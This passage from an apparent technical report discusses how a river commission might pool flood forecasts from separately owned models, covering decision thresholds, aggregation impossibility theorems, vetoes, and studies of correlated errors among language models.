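Once the commission has pooled a forecast of each harm under each option, it needs a rule for choosing an option. The standard rule is to maximise expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose a serious flood would cost the three countries 100 million euros, and the extra summer electricity and irrigation are worth 2 million over the five years. Each percentage point of flood risk then costs 1 million on average, so the new schedule is worth adopting if it raises the risk by less than two points. The treaty's two-point limit on the rise in flood risk is therefore an expected-value rule that assumes these values. If a later study put the cost of a flood at 400 million, the limit should fall to half a point.

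Safety rules often limit the level of risk instead, as in "adopt only if the pooled flood risk is below 14%". Such a limit also sets a trade-off between harms and benefits. A ministry that rejects any plan with more than a 1% chance of a dam collapse is treating a collapse as 100 times as bad as losing the plan's benefits. It also assumes that refusing is safe. If the old schedule carried a 20% flood risk, the 14% limit would still rule out a new schedule that cut the risk to 15%. Comparing the risks of both options, as the Scientist AI Predictor's guardrail does, avoids this problem.

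### Pooling rules that agree only at one half

The choice of pooling rule matters more at some decision thresholds than at others. In one experiment in *Every pooling rule has its world*, a system receives two reports of the probability that an answer is faulty, and either sends the answer to a human reviewer or releases it. The loss from review is a fraction c of the loss from releasing a faulty answer, so the system should ask for review when the pooled probability is above c.

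With two sources and c equal to one half, the linear, geometric and multiplicative pools always lead to the same decision. The linear pool is above one half when p₁ + p₂ > 1. The multiplicative pool is above one half when p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which simplifies to the same condition. The geometric pool takes the square root of both sides, which doesn't change the condition. A benchmark that counts correct yes/no answers at one half therefore gives all three rules the same score when there are two sources. With more sources, the decisions can differ. Reports of 5%, 75% and 75% give 52% under the linear pool, 44% under the geometric pool and 32% under the multiplicative pool.

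At other thresholds, the rules can disagree even with two sources. Reports of 10% and 30% pool to 20%, 18% and 4.5%, so with c at 10% the first two rules lead to review and the multiplicative pool leads to release. Tammet and colleagues measured the average loss beyond what someone with perfect foresight would have incurred, counting a faulty answer as a loss of 1. When the sources had independent evidence and c was 0.2, the multiplicative pool had the lowest possible loss, 0.165 per answer, compared with 0.182 for a mismatched pool. When the two reports answered different readings of the question, the linear pool had the lowest loss, and the multiplicative pool had a higher loss at c = 0.2 and c = 0.8.

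They also scored the pooled probabilities with the logarithmic score. The table gives the loss in bits per forecast, compared with using the correct probability:

| How the two reports arise | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings of the question, one of which applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, shared prior of one half | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, both log-odds twice too large | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

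Each bit of loss halves a gambler's relative wealth, so someone who bet on the linear pool in the second case would have about 1/478 as much money after 100 rounds as someone who bet on the correct probability. The geometric pool is exactly right in only one case, but its worst loss is the smallest of the three, which matters if the commission doesn't know which case it is in. These results come from simulations with two sources and a known structure, so they give the river governments some reason to choose the geometric pool, but not a strong one.

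The scoring rule should also fit the decision threshold. Any reasonably well-behaved proper score for yes/no events is a weighted sum of the losses from wrong decisions at every threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score weights a threshold c in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times larger at 1% than at 50%. A commission that refuses plans at a 1% risk of dam collapse would learn little from comparing models' Brier scores, because most of the errors those scores measure could not change its decision.

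### Agreement for opposite reasons

So far, the governments have agreed on what a flood costs. If they disagree, the commission could pool their beliefs into one forecast, combine their values into one scale, and maximise expected value. It would also seem reasonable to require that the commission never overrule a choice that every government prefers, which economists call the Pareto principle.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider a group whose beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and whose values depend only on its members' values. They require the group to hold any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. They prove that the group can meet both requirements only if it always adopts the same member's beliefs.

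For example, government A might think there is a 90% chance that the next decade will be wet, while government B thinks the chance is 10%. A bank offers them a contract. If the decade is wet, A receives 1 million euros and B pays 2 million. If it is dry, B receives 1 million and A pays 2 million. The bank keeps the 1 million difference either way.

| | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wet decade | +1 | −2 |
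| Dry decade | −2 | +1 |
| Expected, on own belief | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Expected, on the average belief of 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both governments want to sign, but the contract costs them a combined 1 million whatever the weather. No single forecast could make it attractive to both, because A needs the chance of a wet decade to be above two thirds and B needs it to be below one third. A commission that follows the pooled forecast therefore has to refuse a contract that both members want.

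Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper written in 1997, calls this spurious unanimity: the parties agree on what to do, but for opposite reasons. Suppose one plan leads to result c if event E happens and result d if it doesn't, and a second plan does the reverse. A party's expected gain from choosing the first plan is

(P(E) − P(not E)) × (value of c − value of d).

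If one party thinks E is likely and prefers c, both factors are positive. If another thinks E is unlikely and prefers d, both factors are negative, so their product is also positive. In Mongin's example, a poor country unanimously wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Half the people hope it will sweep away their old way of life, and the other half expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life unchanged. Mongin argues that the unanimous vote gives an international funder no reason to build the bridge, because the voters' reasons contradict each other.

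These cases aren't rare. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, any difference in beliefs creates them if the parties' values are opposed on some pair of outcomes. The upstream model's 5% and the downstream model's 30% are both below one half, so the governments agree that a flood is unlikely under "adopt". But suppose a contract depends on "a flood, or no flood and a win on a wheel that wins 40% of the time". The probability of this is 43% using the upstream figure and 58% using the downstream one, so in an even bet the upstream government would bet against it, the downstream government would bet on it, and each would expect to win.

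The conflict remains even if nobody requires beliefs and values to be combined separately. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their values, the only expected-value preferences that keep every strict preference they share are one person's or the other's, which leaves no compromise between them.

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1993; journal version 1995) covers any number of people who satisfy Savage's axioms. It assumes that nobody's probabilities, or nobody's values, are a weighted combination of the others', and that the members agree to some minimal extent. If the group must also satisfy the axioms and follow every strict preference that all the members share, it has to adopt one member's probabilities or one member's values. If the group must also respect unanimous indifference, and side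 with a member who has a strict preference when the others are indifferent, no group preference meets all the conditions unless the members' probabilities or values are identical.

The exception for identical values is useful to the river governments. If the members share a scale of values, a plan's expected value under the linear pool is the weighted average of the members' own expected values, so it is positive whenever all of theirs are. A treaty that gave each country a fixed share of all the costs and benefits would come close to a shared scale, at least for harms that money can measure. But Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) show in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* that members with the same values can still gain by exaggerating their beliefs.

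### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, respond by weakening the Pareto principle. In their example, two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling the duel off at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks he has more than a five-in-six chance of winning. If both prefer to fight, at least one of them is wrong about his chances. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the duellists' agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, but they don't claim that society should stop it.

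Their replacement condition requires the group to be indifferent between two options only when every member is indifferent between them and all members agree on the probability of every outcome under both. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities and values are linear combinations of the members' probabilities and values, respectively.

The first step of the proof helps explain why. If every government gives an event a 50% chance, each is indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if it doesn't. The commission must then be indifferent too, so its probability for the event must also be 50%. The rest of the proof extends this to other probabilities.

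The theorem gives the linear pool a justification that doesn't depend on accuracy. It also leaves the two sets of weights separate, so the river governments could weight forecasts by the models' records and still count each country's losses equally. But it doesn't guarantee that any weight is positive, and ruling out giving one member all the weight takes extra conditions.

A later paper, *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), argues that there is no reason for one theorem to settle both what a group should believe, which is a question about evidence, and how to weigh its members' welfare, which is a question of ethics.

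Agreement on probabilities can be misleading. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), which also restricts its unanimity condition to options on which beliefs agree, discusses this problem as "complementary ignorance". In a race with three horses, suppose one person knows that horse 1 can't win, another knows that horse 2 can't win, and each gives the remaining two horses equal chances. Both put horse 3 at 50%, and so does their average. Both would refuse to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if horse 3 wins. But their combined knowledge makes horse 3 certain to win, and the geometric pool gives it 100%, because a zero from either person eliminates a horse. The reply is that people's beliefs may differ for reasons other than information, in which case the 100% would be unfounded.

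Mongin gives a sharper example. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which, say, one ball in twenty is white, then put it back without telling anyone its colour. Each reports the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball reports 5%, the chance that the other person also drew white. If both report 5%, an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is certain to be even. Averaging the reports gives 5%, and multiplying their odds gives less.

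The problem disappears if the two people see each other's reports and answer again, since each can then work out what the other drew. Governments that won't share snowpack readings could still exchange forecasts, run their models again with one another's forecasts as input, and pool the second-round forecasts. Mongin conjectures that in more complicated cases no fixed number of rounds is always enough.

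*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) requires the group's preferences to satisfy expected utility and to change by Bayesian updating when evidence arrives. If the rule must also satisfy continuity and a minimal form of the Pareto principle, it has to combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically. Gilboa and colleagues' linear rule for beliefs does not update consistently, while Dietrich's geometric rule does not always preserve the members' agreement that an event has an even chance, as in the horse race.

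Replacing single probabilities with ranges doesn't remove the conflict either. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes a 2016 theorem about people who prefer one option to another only if it is better across their whole range. If the group follows every unanimous preference, its own range must lie inside the range of each member with a positive weight. An upstream range of 5–12% and a downstream range of 20–40% don't overlap, so at least one government must have no weight. The paper also proves a new impossibility theorem for groups with more flexible preferences. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) attributes the limits of the 2016 theorem to cases where people agree for opposite reasons.

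That kind of agreement can also arise between people who share the same range, according to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025). In the bank contract, if both governments regarded every chance of a wet decade from 20% to 80% as plausible, each could find a chance in that range that made signing worthwhile, but no single chance would make it worthwhile for both. The paper avoids the resulting impossibility by requiring the group to respect agreement only between people with common tastes. For the river commission, a simple safeguard is to calculate each government's expected gain at the pooled forecast. If they all want a plan that would leave them all worse off at that forecast, they should discuss their forecasts before signing.

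### Cautious rules and vetoes

Some governments would rather not average at all when a mistake could flood a capital. They might act on the highest forecast of harm, on a high percentile of the forecasts, or give every model a veto. The table applies several rules to the river forecasts, with the two-point limit:

| Rule | Flood if "adopt" | Flood if "keep" | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
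| Median | 10.0% | 12.0% | −2.0 | adopt |
| Average | 15.0% | 12.3% | +2.7 | keep |
| 90th percentile | 26.0% | 14.4% | +11.6 | keep |
| Highest forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% | +15.0 | keep |

With only three models, the 90th percentile is nearly the highest forecast. The old schedule also stays if any model that forecasts a rise of more than two points can veto the change, because the downstream model forecasts a rise of 15.

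A veto can be stricter than acting on the highest forecast. Suppose one model gives 10% under "adopt" and 5% under "keep", and another gives 12% and 15%. The highest forecasts are 12% for "adopt" and 15% for "keep", so the new schedule looks safer, but the first model's forecasts would trigger a veto because its figure for "adopt" is higher than its figure for "keep".

Whether to refuse the new schedule depends on which model is right. If a flood costs 100 million and the summer benefits are worth 2 million, the new schedule has an expected value of +7 million on the upstream figures, +4 million on the midstream figures and −13 million on the downstream figures. If the upstream and midstream models are equally likely to be right, refusal is the better choice when the downstream model has more than about a 30% chance of being right. Equal weights give it a 33% chance, so the average narrowly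 favours the old schedule.

Measuring how often a rule goes wrong takes many decisions, so suppose river commissions receive 1,000 proposals, 100 of which would cause a serious flood. Three models assess each proposal. Each model flags 80% of the harmful proposals and 10% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A calibrated model then reports a 47% risk for a proposal it flags and 2.4% for one it doesn't.

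| Commission refuses if | Harmless proposals refused (of 900) | Harmful proposals accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| any model raises an alarm | 244 | 0.8 |
| at least two do | 25 | 10.4 |
| all three do | 0.9 | 48.8 |

To compare these errors, the commission needs the cost of a refusal as a fraction of the cost of a flood. Call it c, as in the review experiment. A needless refusal costs c. An accepted harmful proposal costs 1 − c more than it had to, since someone with perfect foresight would have paid c to refuse it. The next table gives the total avoidable cost for the 1,000 proposals, in units of one flood, when the commission refuses any proposal whose pooled risk is above c:

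| Cost of a refusal (c) | Highest forecast, or any veto | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.1 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 49.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 40% | 98.0 | 29.6 | 16.3 |

The veto works well only when the loss from refusing is very small. If exactly one of the three models raises an alarm, the true risk is 4.2%, so refusing on a single alarm is worthwhile only if c is below 4.2%. The average overstates the risk after one alarm, giving 17%, and understates it after two, giving 32% when the true risk is 61%. With c at 40%, using the average therefore means refusing only when all three models raise an alarm, and accepting nearly half of the harmful proposals.

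A veto blocks more harmless proposals as more parties join. With ten such models, at least one would raise an alarm for 65% of the harmless proposals. A rule that required three alarms out of ten, which is close to using a high percentile, would refuse 7% of the harmless proposals and accept fewer than one in 10,000 of the harmful ones. These figures depend heavily on the models' errors being independent. If the models tend to overlook the same harms, neither a veto nor a large panel protects the governments as well. A veto also lets any owner block a proposal by altering one number.

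Taking the highest forecast isn't always cautious, either. Tammet and colleagues show that the maximum is the right combination when each report is the probability of a different event, one event contains the other, and the question is whether at least one will happen. Suppose the 5%, 10% and 30% were the chances of three different causes of flooding: a failed spillway, a breached levee and a storm on a tributary. If the causes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 40%. Without knowing how they are related, the commission could only say that the chance was between 30% and 45%, so taking the highest forecast would mean choosing the lowest chance of flooding consistent with the reports.

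### Combining recommendations instead of forecasts

Another approach is to judge a combination of forecasts by the results of the decisions it leads to. *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization*, a 2025 conference paper by Globus Harris, Gupta and colleagues, considers several models that each predict a list of quantities, such as the returns on a set of shares. A decision-maker takes an action by allocating an amount to each quantity within fixed limits, and the payoff is the sum of each quantity times the amount allocated to it. Each model has a policy, which is the action it recommends in each situation.

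One of their two methods uses the models' recommendations but not their predictions. This suits separately governed models, because an owner would reveal only what its model would do. The commission keeps one predictive model of its own and corrects it with past data. For daily dam operations, it might predict how much water will flow into the reservoir. Suppose that on days when the upstream model recommended holding water back, the commission's model predicted an average of 100 cubic metres per second and the gauges measured an average of 120. The method adds 20 to the predictions for all such days. It does the same for every other model's recommendations and for the commission's own, until no group of days has a sizeable average error. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process has to end.

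The corrected model can then estimate, on average, what any of the policies would earn. The guarantee follows in three steps:

- the commission's policy earns about what its own model estimates;
- that estimate is at least as high as the model's estimate for any other policy, because the commission always picks the action with the best estimate;
- the model's estimate for any other policy is about what that policy really earns.

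So the commission's policy does at least as well as every policy it started with, up to a small error that shrinks as the corrections become finer. This is also true if we count only the days when a given model made a given recommendation.

Their other method needs the models themselves. In each situation, it follows the model that predicts the highest payoff for its own recommendation. Without corrections, this favours overestimates. If two models each estimate a payoff of 10 with an independent error of plus or minus 2, the higher estimate averages 11. The method therefore corrects each model on exactly those situations in which that model would be chosen. The combination can then beat the best single model. If one model's advice earns 10 on even days and 4 on odd days, and another's does the reverse, each averages 7, but following the better one each day earns 10.

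This second guarantee compares the combination with the corrected models, not the originals. Correcting a model makes its predictions more accurate but can worsen the decisions based on them. Correction also requires the right to edit every model, which the river governments don't have.

Both methods assume that future situations resemble the past data and that everyone agrees on one payoff, so they don't resolve the conflict over values. They also need outcome data for every quantity, including those that the chosen action didn't use. Investors can see the prices of shares they didn't buy, but nobody can observe the floods that a rejected schedule would have caused. If an owner changes its model after the commission has made its corrections, the guarantee doesn't hold again until the commission has collected enough new data. The methods therefore suit daily water releases, which provide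 thousands of past decisions to learn from, much better than a single vote on a five-year schedule.

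## When the models share their errors

The veto in the river example looked almost perfect because the three models' errors were independent. Each model caught 80% of the harmful proposals, and all three missed the same one less than 1% of the time. Suppose that 15 of the 100 harmful proposals involve a danger that none of the models detects, such as heavy rain on deep snow, and that each model independently catches 94% of the other 85. Each model still catches 80% overall, but a commission that refuses a proposal on any alarm now accepts about 15 harmful proposals instead of 0.8. Adding more models that miss the same danger wouldn't help.

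### What correlation does to an average

Correlation measures how closely two models' errors move together. It is 0 if there is no tendency for them to rise and fall together, and 1 if they do so in exact proportion. Suppose k forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², which is the average squared error after removing any constant bias, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the sum contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) shared terms of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

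σ² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

The average of n independent forecasts has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of forecasts:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

As k grows, this number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation r | 3 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

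Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

Suppose each river model's flood forecast is typically off by 10 percentage points. Averaging three forecasts with independent errors would cut the typical error to 5.8 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the typical error is 8.6 points, and adding more such models could not bring it below 7.7. Commissions that ignore the correlation will also be too sure of the result, and *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* warns that the confidence bands around a combined forecast can then be much too narrow.

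The formula leaves out constant bias, which averaging doesn't reduce. If all three models understate flood risks by five points, so does their average. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) separates this common bias from the biases that vary between evaluators and from random noise. Averaging twelve evaluators cuts the noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's, which makes the panel's answers much steadier. But if the evaluators' varying biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces those biases only as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the answers don't become much more accurate.

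### Multiplying odds counts shared evidence repeatedly

When models share evidence, averaging their forecasts loses some of its benefit, but multiplying their odds makes the combined forecast worse. Suppose all three river models start from even odds and read the same satellite survey, which shows a snow pattern three times as common before floods as at other times. Each model correctly reports odds of three to one, or 75%. The linear pool, the geometric pool and the median all return 75%. The multiplicative pool gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to one, or 96.4%. There would be no flood in 25% of such cases, seven times as often as the multiplicative pool implies. Ten models reading the same survey would give odds of 59,049 to one.

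If each model had found independent evidence of that strength, odds of 27 to one would be right, and the reports would look the same.

When the evidence is partly shared, the governments can treat the public part as an extended prior. Suppose three models start at even odds. A public survey triples the odds for every model, and each model also has a private reading that doubles them, so each forecast is six to one. Multiplying the forecasts gives 216 to one, but the survey should count only once, so the right odds are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 to one. As in Dietrich's method, every owner would have to report a second forecast, here one based only on an agreed list of public data. That forecast is three to one, and dividing 216 by three twice gives 24. This correction fails if the models' forecasts contain the same error about the public data, because the shared error still counts once in full.

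Levy and Razin, in *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures*, give an example from the 2016 US presidential election. The forecaster Nate Silver calculated that Hillary Clinton would have had a 99.8% chance of winning if polling errors in different states had been independent. His own model allowed for polls being wrong in many states at once, and gave Donald Trump a much better chance.

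### How often language models make the same mistakes

The largest measurement is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models' errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors.

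Two models' wrong answers matched more often if the models came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. After allowing for company and architecture, pairs of more accurate models still matched more often than pairs of weaker ones. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

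They also found that when one model grades another, the grader tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The downstream government therefore couldn't rely on its own model to check the upstream model's forecasts.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one.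 When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of the same accuracy.

Other papers have applied the same formula to different tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated a prediction market in which ten agents running on the same model traded. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities.

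| Source | Forecasts or votes | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models, 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges, several families | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 open-weight judges | about 0.2 | 3.5 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 10 agents on one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |

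In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so using different families reduced the correlation but left most of it.

Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions, about 350 from each model on each question. This let them separate the error a model repeats on a question from the noise that changes between its answers. The repeated error made up about 91% of the variance. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore reduced its error by only 1.7%, compared with 74% to 79% if each answer had been unbiased. A government that averages thirty runs of its flood model may gain just as little.

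The 15 models also made similar mistakes. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

Three rounds of debate among the models shrank the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. The debating models had no private evidence to exchange. If the river governments let their models respond to one another's forecasts, growing agreement would be a good sign only if it came from private readings.

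Most of these studies used models smaller or older than the best ones available in late 2026. The tasks also had known answers, so forecasts of real events need a separate test.

### Forecast errors and the outcome they share

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise", equivalent to about 1.3 independent models.

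Both figures need correcting. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and every model faces the same outcome. Suppose two models know that a coin is fair and always forecast a 50% chance of heads. Their errors are both −0.5 when it lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails, so the correlation is exactly 1 and the two models count as one, even though both forecast perfectly.

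Adding independent mistakes barely changes the result. Suppose each model's forecast is 0.5 plus its own random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the variance of each model's error, and the coin adds 0.25, which both models share. The correlation is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96,

even though the models' mistakes have nothing to do with each other. This is well above Spiro's 0.77.

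*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) distinguishes treating a forecast as an estimate of an event's true probability from treating it as a prediction of the outcome. When errors are measured against the outcome, their correlation correctly predicts how little averaging will improve the Brier score. But that correlation reflects both the models' shared mistakes and the unpredictability of events, which no forecaster can remove.

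The effective number of 1.3 is a separate slip. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18 independent ones. The figure of 1.3 is 1/0.77, the limit as the number of models grows.

Spiro's other results help separate the models' mistakes from the unpredictability of the outcomes. Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. Calculated from the published scores, biases and correlations, this difference has a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points, depending on the pair, so the models are far from acting as a single forecaster.

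The correlation can be roughly corrected for the unpredictability of the outcomes. After removing each model's average bias, the error variance averages 0.162, and the part shared by two models averages 0.125. The human crowd on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. Someone who made perfect use of everything the crowd and the models knew would have scored at least as well, so unpredictability accounts for at most 0.084 of each figure. Subtracting 0.084 from both leaves 0.041 of shared mistakes out of 0.078, a correlation of about 0.5. If the questions were more predictable than the crowd's score suggests, the correlation would be higher, up to the original 0.77. Three models are therefore equivalent to between about 1.2 and 1.5 independent ones.

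Some of the remaining shared error probably comes from missing news. The models were given only the question and some background, while the crowd could follow events. Governments that feed current gauge readings into their models would avoid part of this error, but not necessarily the models' bias. All three models gave probabilities that were 7 to 14 points too high on average.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between models' forecasts without using the outcomes. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to Gemini 3 Pro, and Grok 4 was further away. The researchers had collected the research for each question in advance, so some of the similarity may come from the models reading the same material. The forecasts may also be similar because they are good.

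### Similar models or hard questions

The shared outcome inflates only the forecasting results, but every measurement of shared error needs a baseline for how often independent models would err together. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline largely determines the conclusion.

The simplest baseline for how often two models should match uses only their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 70% of the time should both be right on 49% of questions and both be wrong on 9%, so they should match on 58%. Suppose half of the questions are easy and every model gets them right, while each model gets 40% of the hard ones right, independently of the others. Each is still right 70% of the time, but they match on all of the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. The extra matches come entirely from differences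 in difficulty between questions, but anyone using the simple baseline would conclude that the models were too alike.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues, with a baseline that estimates the difficulty of every answer option. The correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

However, they had to estimate the difficulty from the models' own answers. In a second experiment, they analysed only OpenAI's models and found almost no excess correlation, because any mistake the models shared made the question look hard. The correlation appeared when they added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. Similarly, 40 very similar statistical models that predict people's incomes looked independent until the comparison included different kinds of model. If all language models have the same blind spot, this method will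 classify the affected questions as difficult.

They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent. They don't claim the models are independent, and they say they can't tell which explanation is right for HELM.

Kohli's test partly avoids the circularity because it measures difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each item. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for simulated independent voters with the same accuracy at each level of difficulty. Difficulty explained 7% of the shortfall when items were divided into three levels and 13.5% when they were divided into ten. But people and models may find different items difficult, so the test doesn't settle the dispute either.

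The river commission can mostly ignore this dispute when it judges how far to trust a pooled forecast. If all three models miss floods caused by rain on snow, their average will miss them too, whether the models are alike or such floods are hard to predict. The cause matters when the commission decides how to reduce the error. Adding a model built differently could help if the three are alike, but if the floods are hard to predict, the commission probably needs better snow measurements.

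### Why separate owners can have similar models

Three governments can control their models separately but train them on much the same material. Spiro suggests three reasons for similar errors: developers train on large parts of the same public internet, they use similar methods to adjust models to human ratings, and most language models have a similar design. Spiro didn't test these conjectures against each other. The regression by Kim and colleagues supports a role for shared design, but it also links similar errors to accuracy, which suggests that models may become more alike as they improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors.

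Some shared errors may come from people. Spiro compared the models' average bias on five kinds of question with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared, and found a correlation of 0.87. A correlation across only five categories is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that models learn human misjudgements from their training text. If most published accounts of a river understate its floods, all three governments' models could learn the same mistake from them.

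Developers can also train a model on text written by another company's model, a practice called distillation, which may pass on errors as well as skills. Several governments could also adapt the same open-weight model. Each would own a separate copy, but the extra copies might add little to a combined forecast, as with the ten agents that were worth 1.4 forecasters. An owner may not know what data its supplier used to train the model.

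National climate models are a precedent, since some of them share code across countries. Norway's NorESM grew out of the American CESM, and Australia's ACCESS uses an atmosphere model from the British Met Office. An average of projections from the four countries' models therefore counts some of the same code, along with any errors in it, more than once.

The river governments each have private data, whereas researchers in these studies usually gave every model the same question and background. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) studies forecasters that share some public evidence and each have some private evidence. In its simplified model, forecasters that share all their evidence make identical errors and gain nothing from averaging, but any private evidence leaves some independent error that averaging can cancel. The gain is smaller if the forecasters run on the same underlying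 model, because they then misread their private evidence in similar ways. The measured correlations may therefore be too high for governments with secret snowpack readings, provided that those readings actually influence the forecasts. To check this, each government could publish how much its forecast changes when it removes the private data, although its neighbours would have to trust the result.

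### Pooling rules for unknown dependence

Governments that can't estimate how their models' evidence overlaps can look for a rule with a tolerable worst case. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) compare a pooling rule with an imaginary expert who sees all the evidence and knows how it arose. The rule's *regret* is how much worse its expected Brier score is than the expert's. It equals the average squared distance between the two forecasts, so a regret of 0.0225 corresponds to a typical distance of 15 percentage points.

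Without any assumption about the evidence, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25. Suppose two models each see one of two fair coin tosses, and the question is whether the tosses match. Each model can only report 50%, although the two tosses together settle the question. The rule receives the same two reports every time, so it can't do better than answering 50%, which gives a regret of 0.25. A rule that ignores the models and always answers 50% also has a regret of at most 0.25. The worst case comes from evidence that is useful only when combined, which a rule can't recover from the reported probabilities.

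The guarantees improve a great deal if one model has all the other's evidence and more, even if the commission doesn't know which model that is. The plain average can do badly. If one model has no evidence and forecasts 50%, while the other has conclusive evidence and correctly forecasts 0% or 100%, the average is always 25 points off, a regret of 0.0625. Following whichever forecast is further from 50% can be worse, with a regret of at least 0.071.

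Arieli and colleagues found the best possible rule for this case. It is a weighted average that weights each forecast p in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), so forecasts near 0% or 100% count more. When forecasts are more than 40 points apart, the rule uses the square roots of these weights. Under "adopt", the midstream forecast of 10% and the downstream forecast of 30% get weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which gives 16% instead of the plain average of 20%. The rule's worst-case regret is 0.0225.

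To see why no rule can do better, suppose one model forecasts 19% and the other 81%, and either could be the better informed. The best the rule can do is forecast 50%, which is off by 0.31 whether the right answer is 19% or 81%. Arieli and colleagues construct a situation where this happens about 24% of the time, and 0.24 × 0.31² gives roughly 0.0225.

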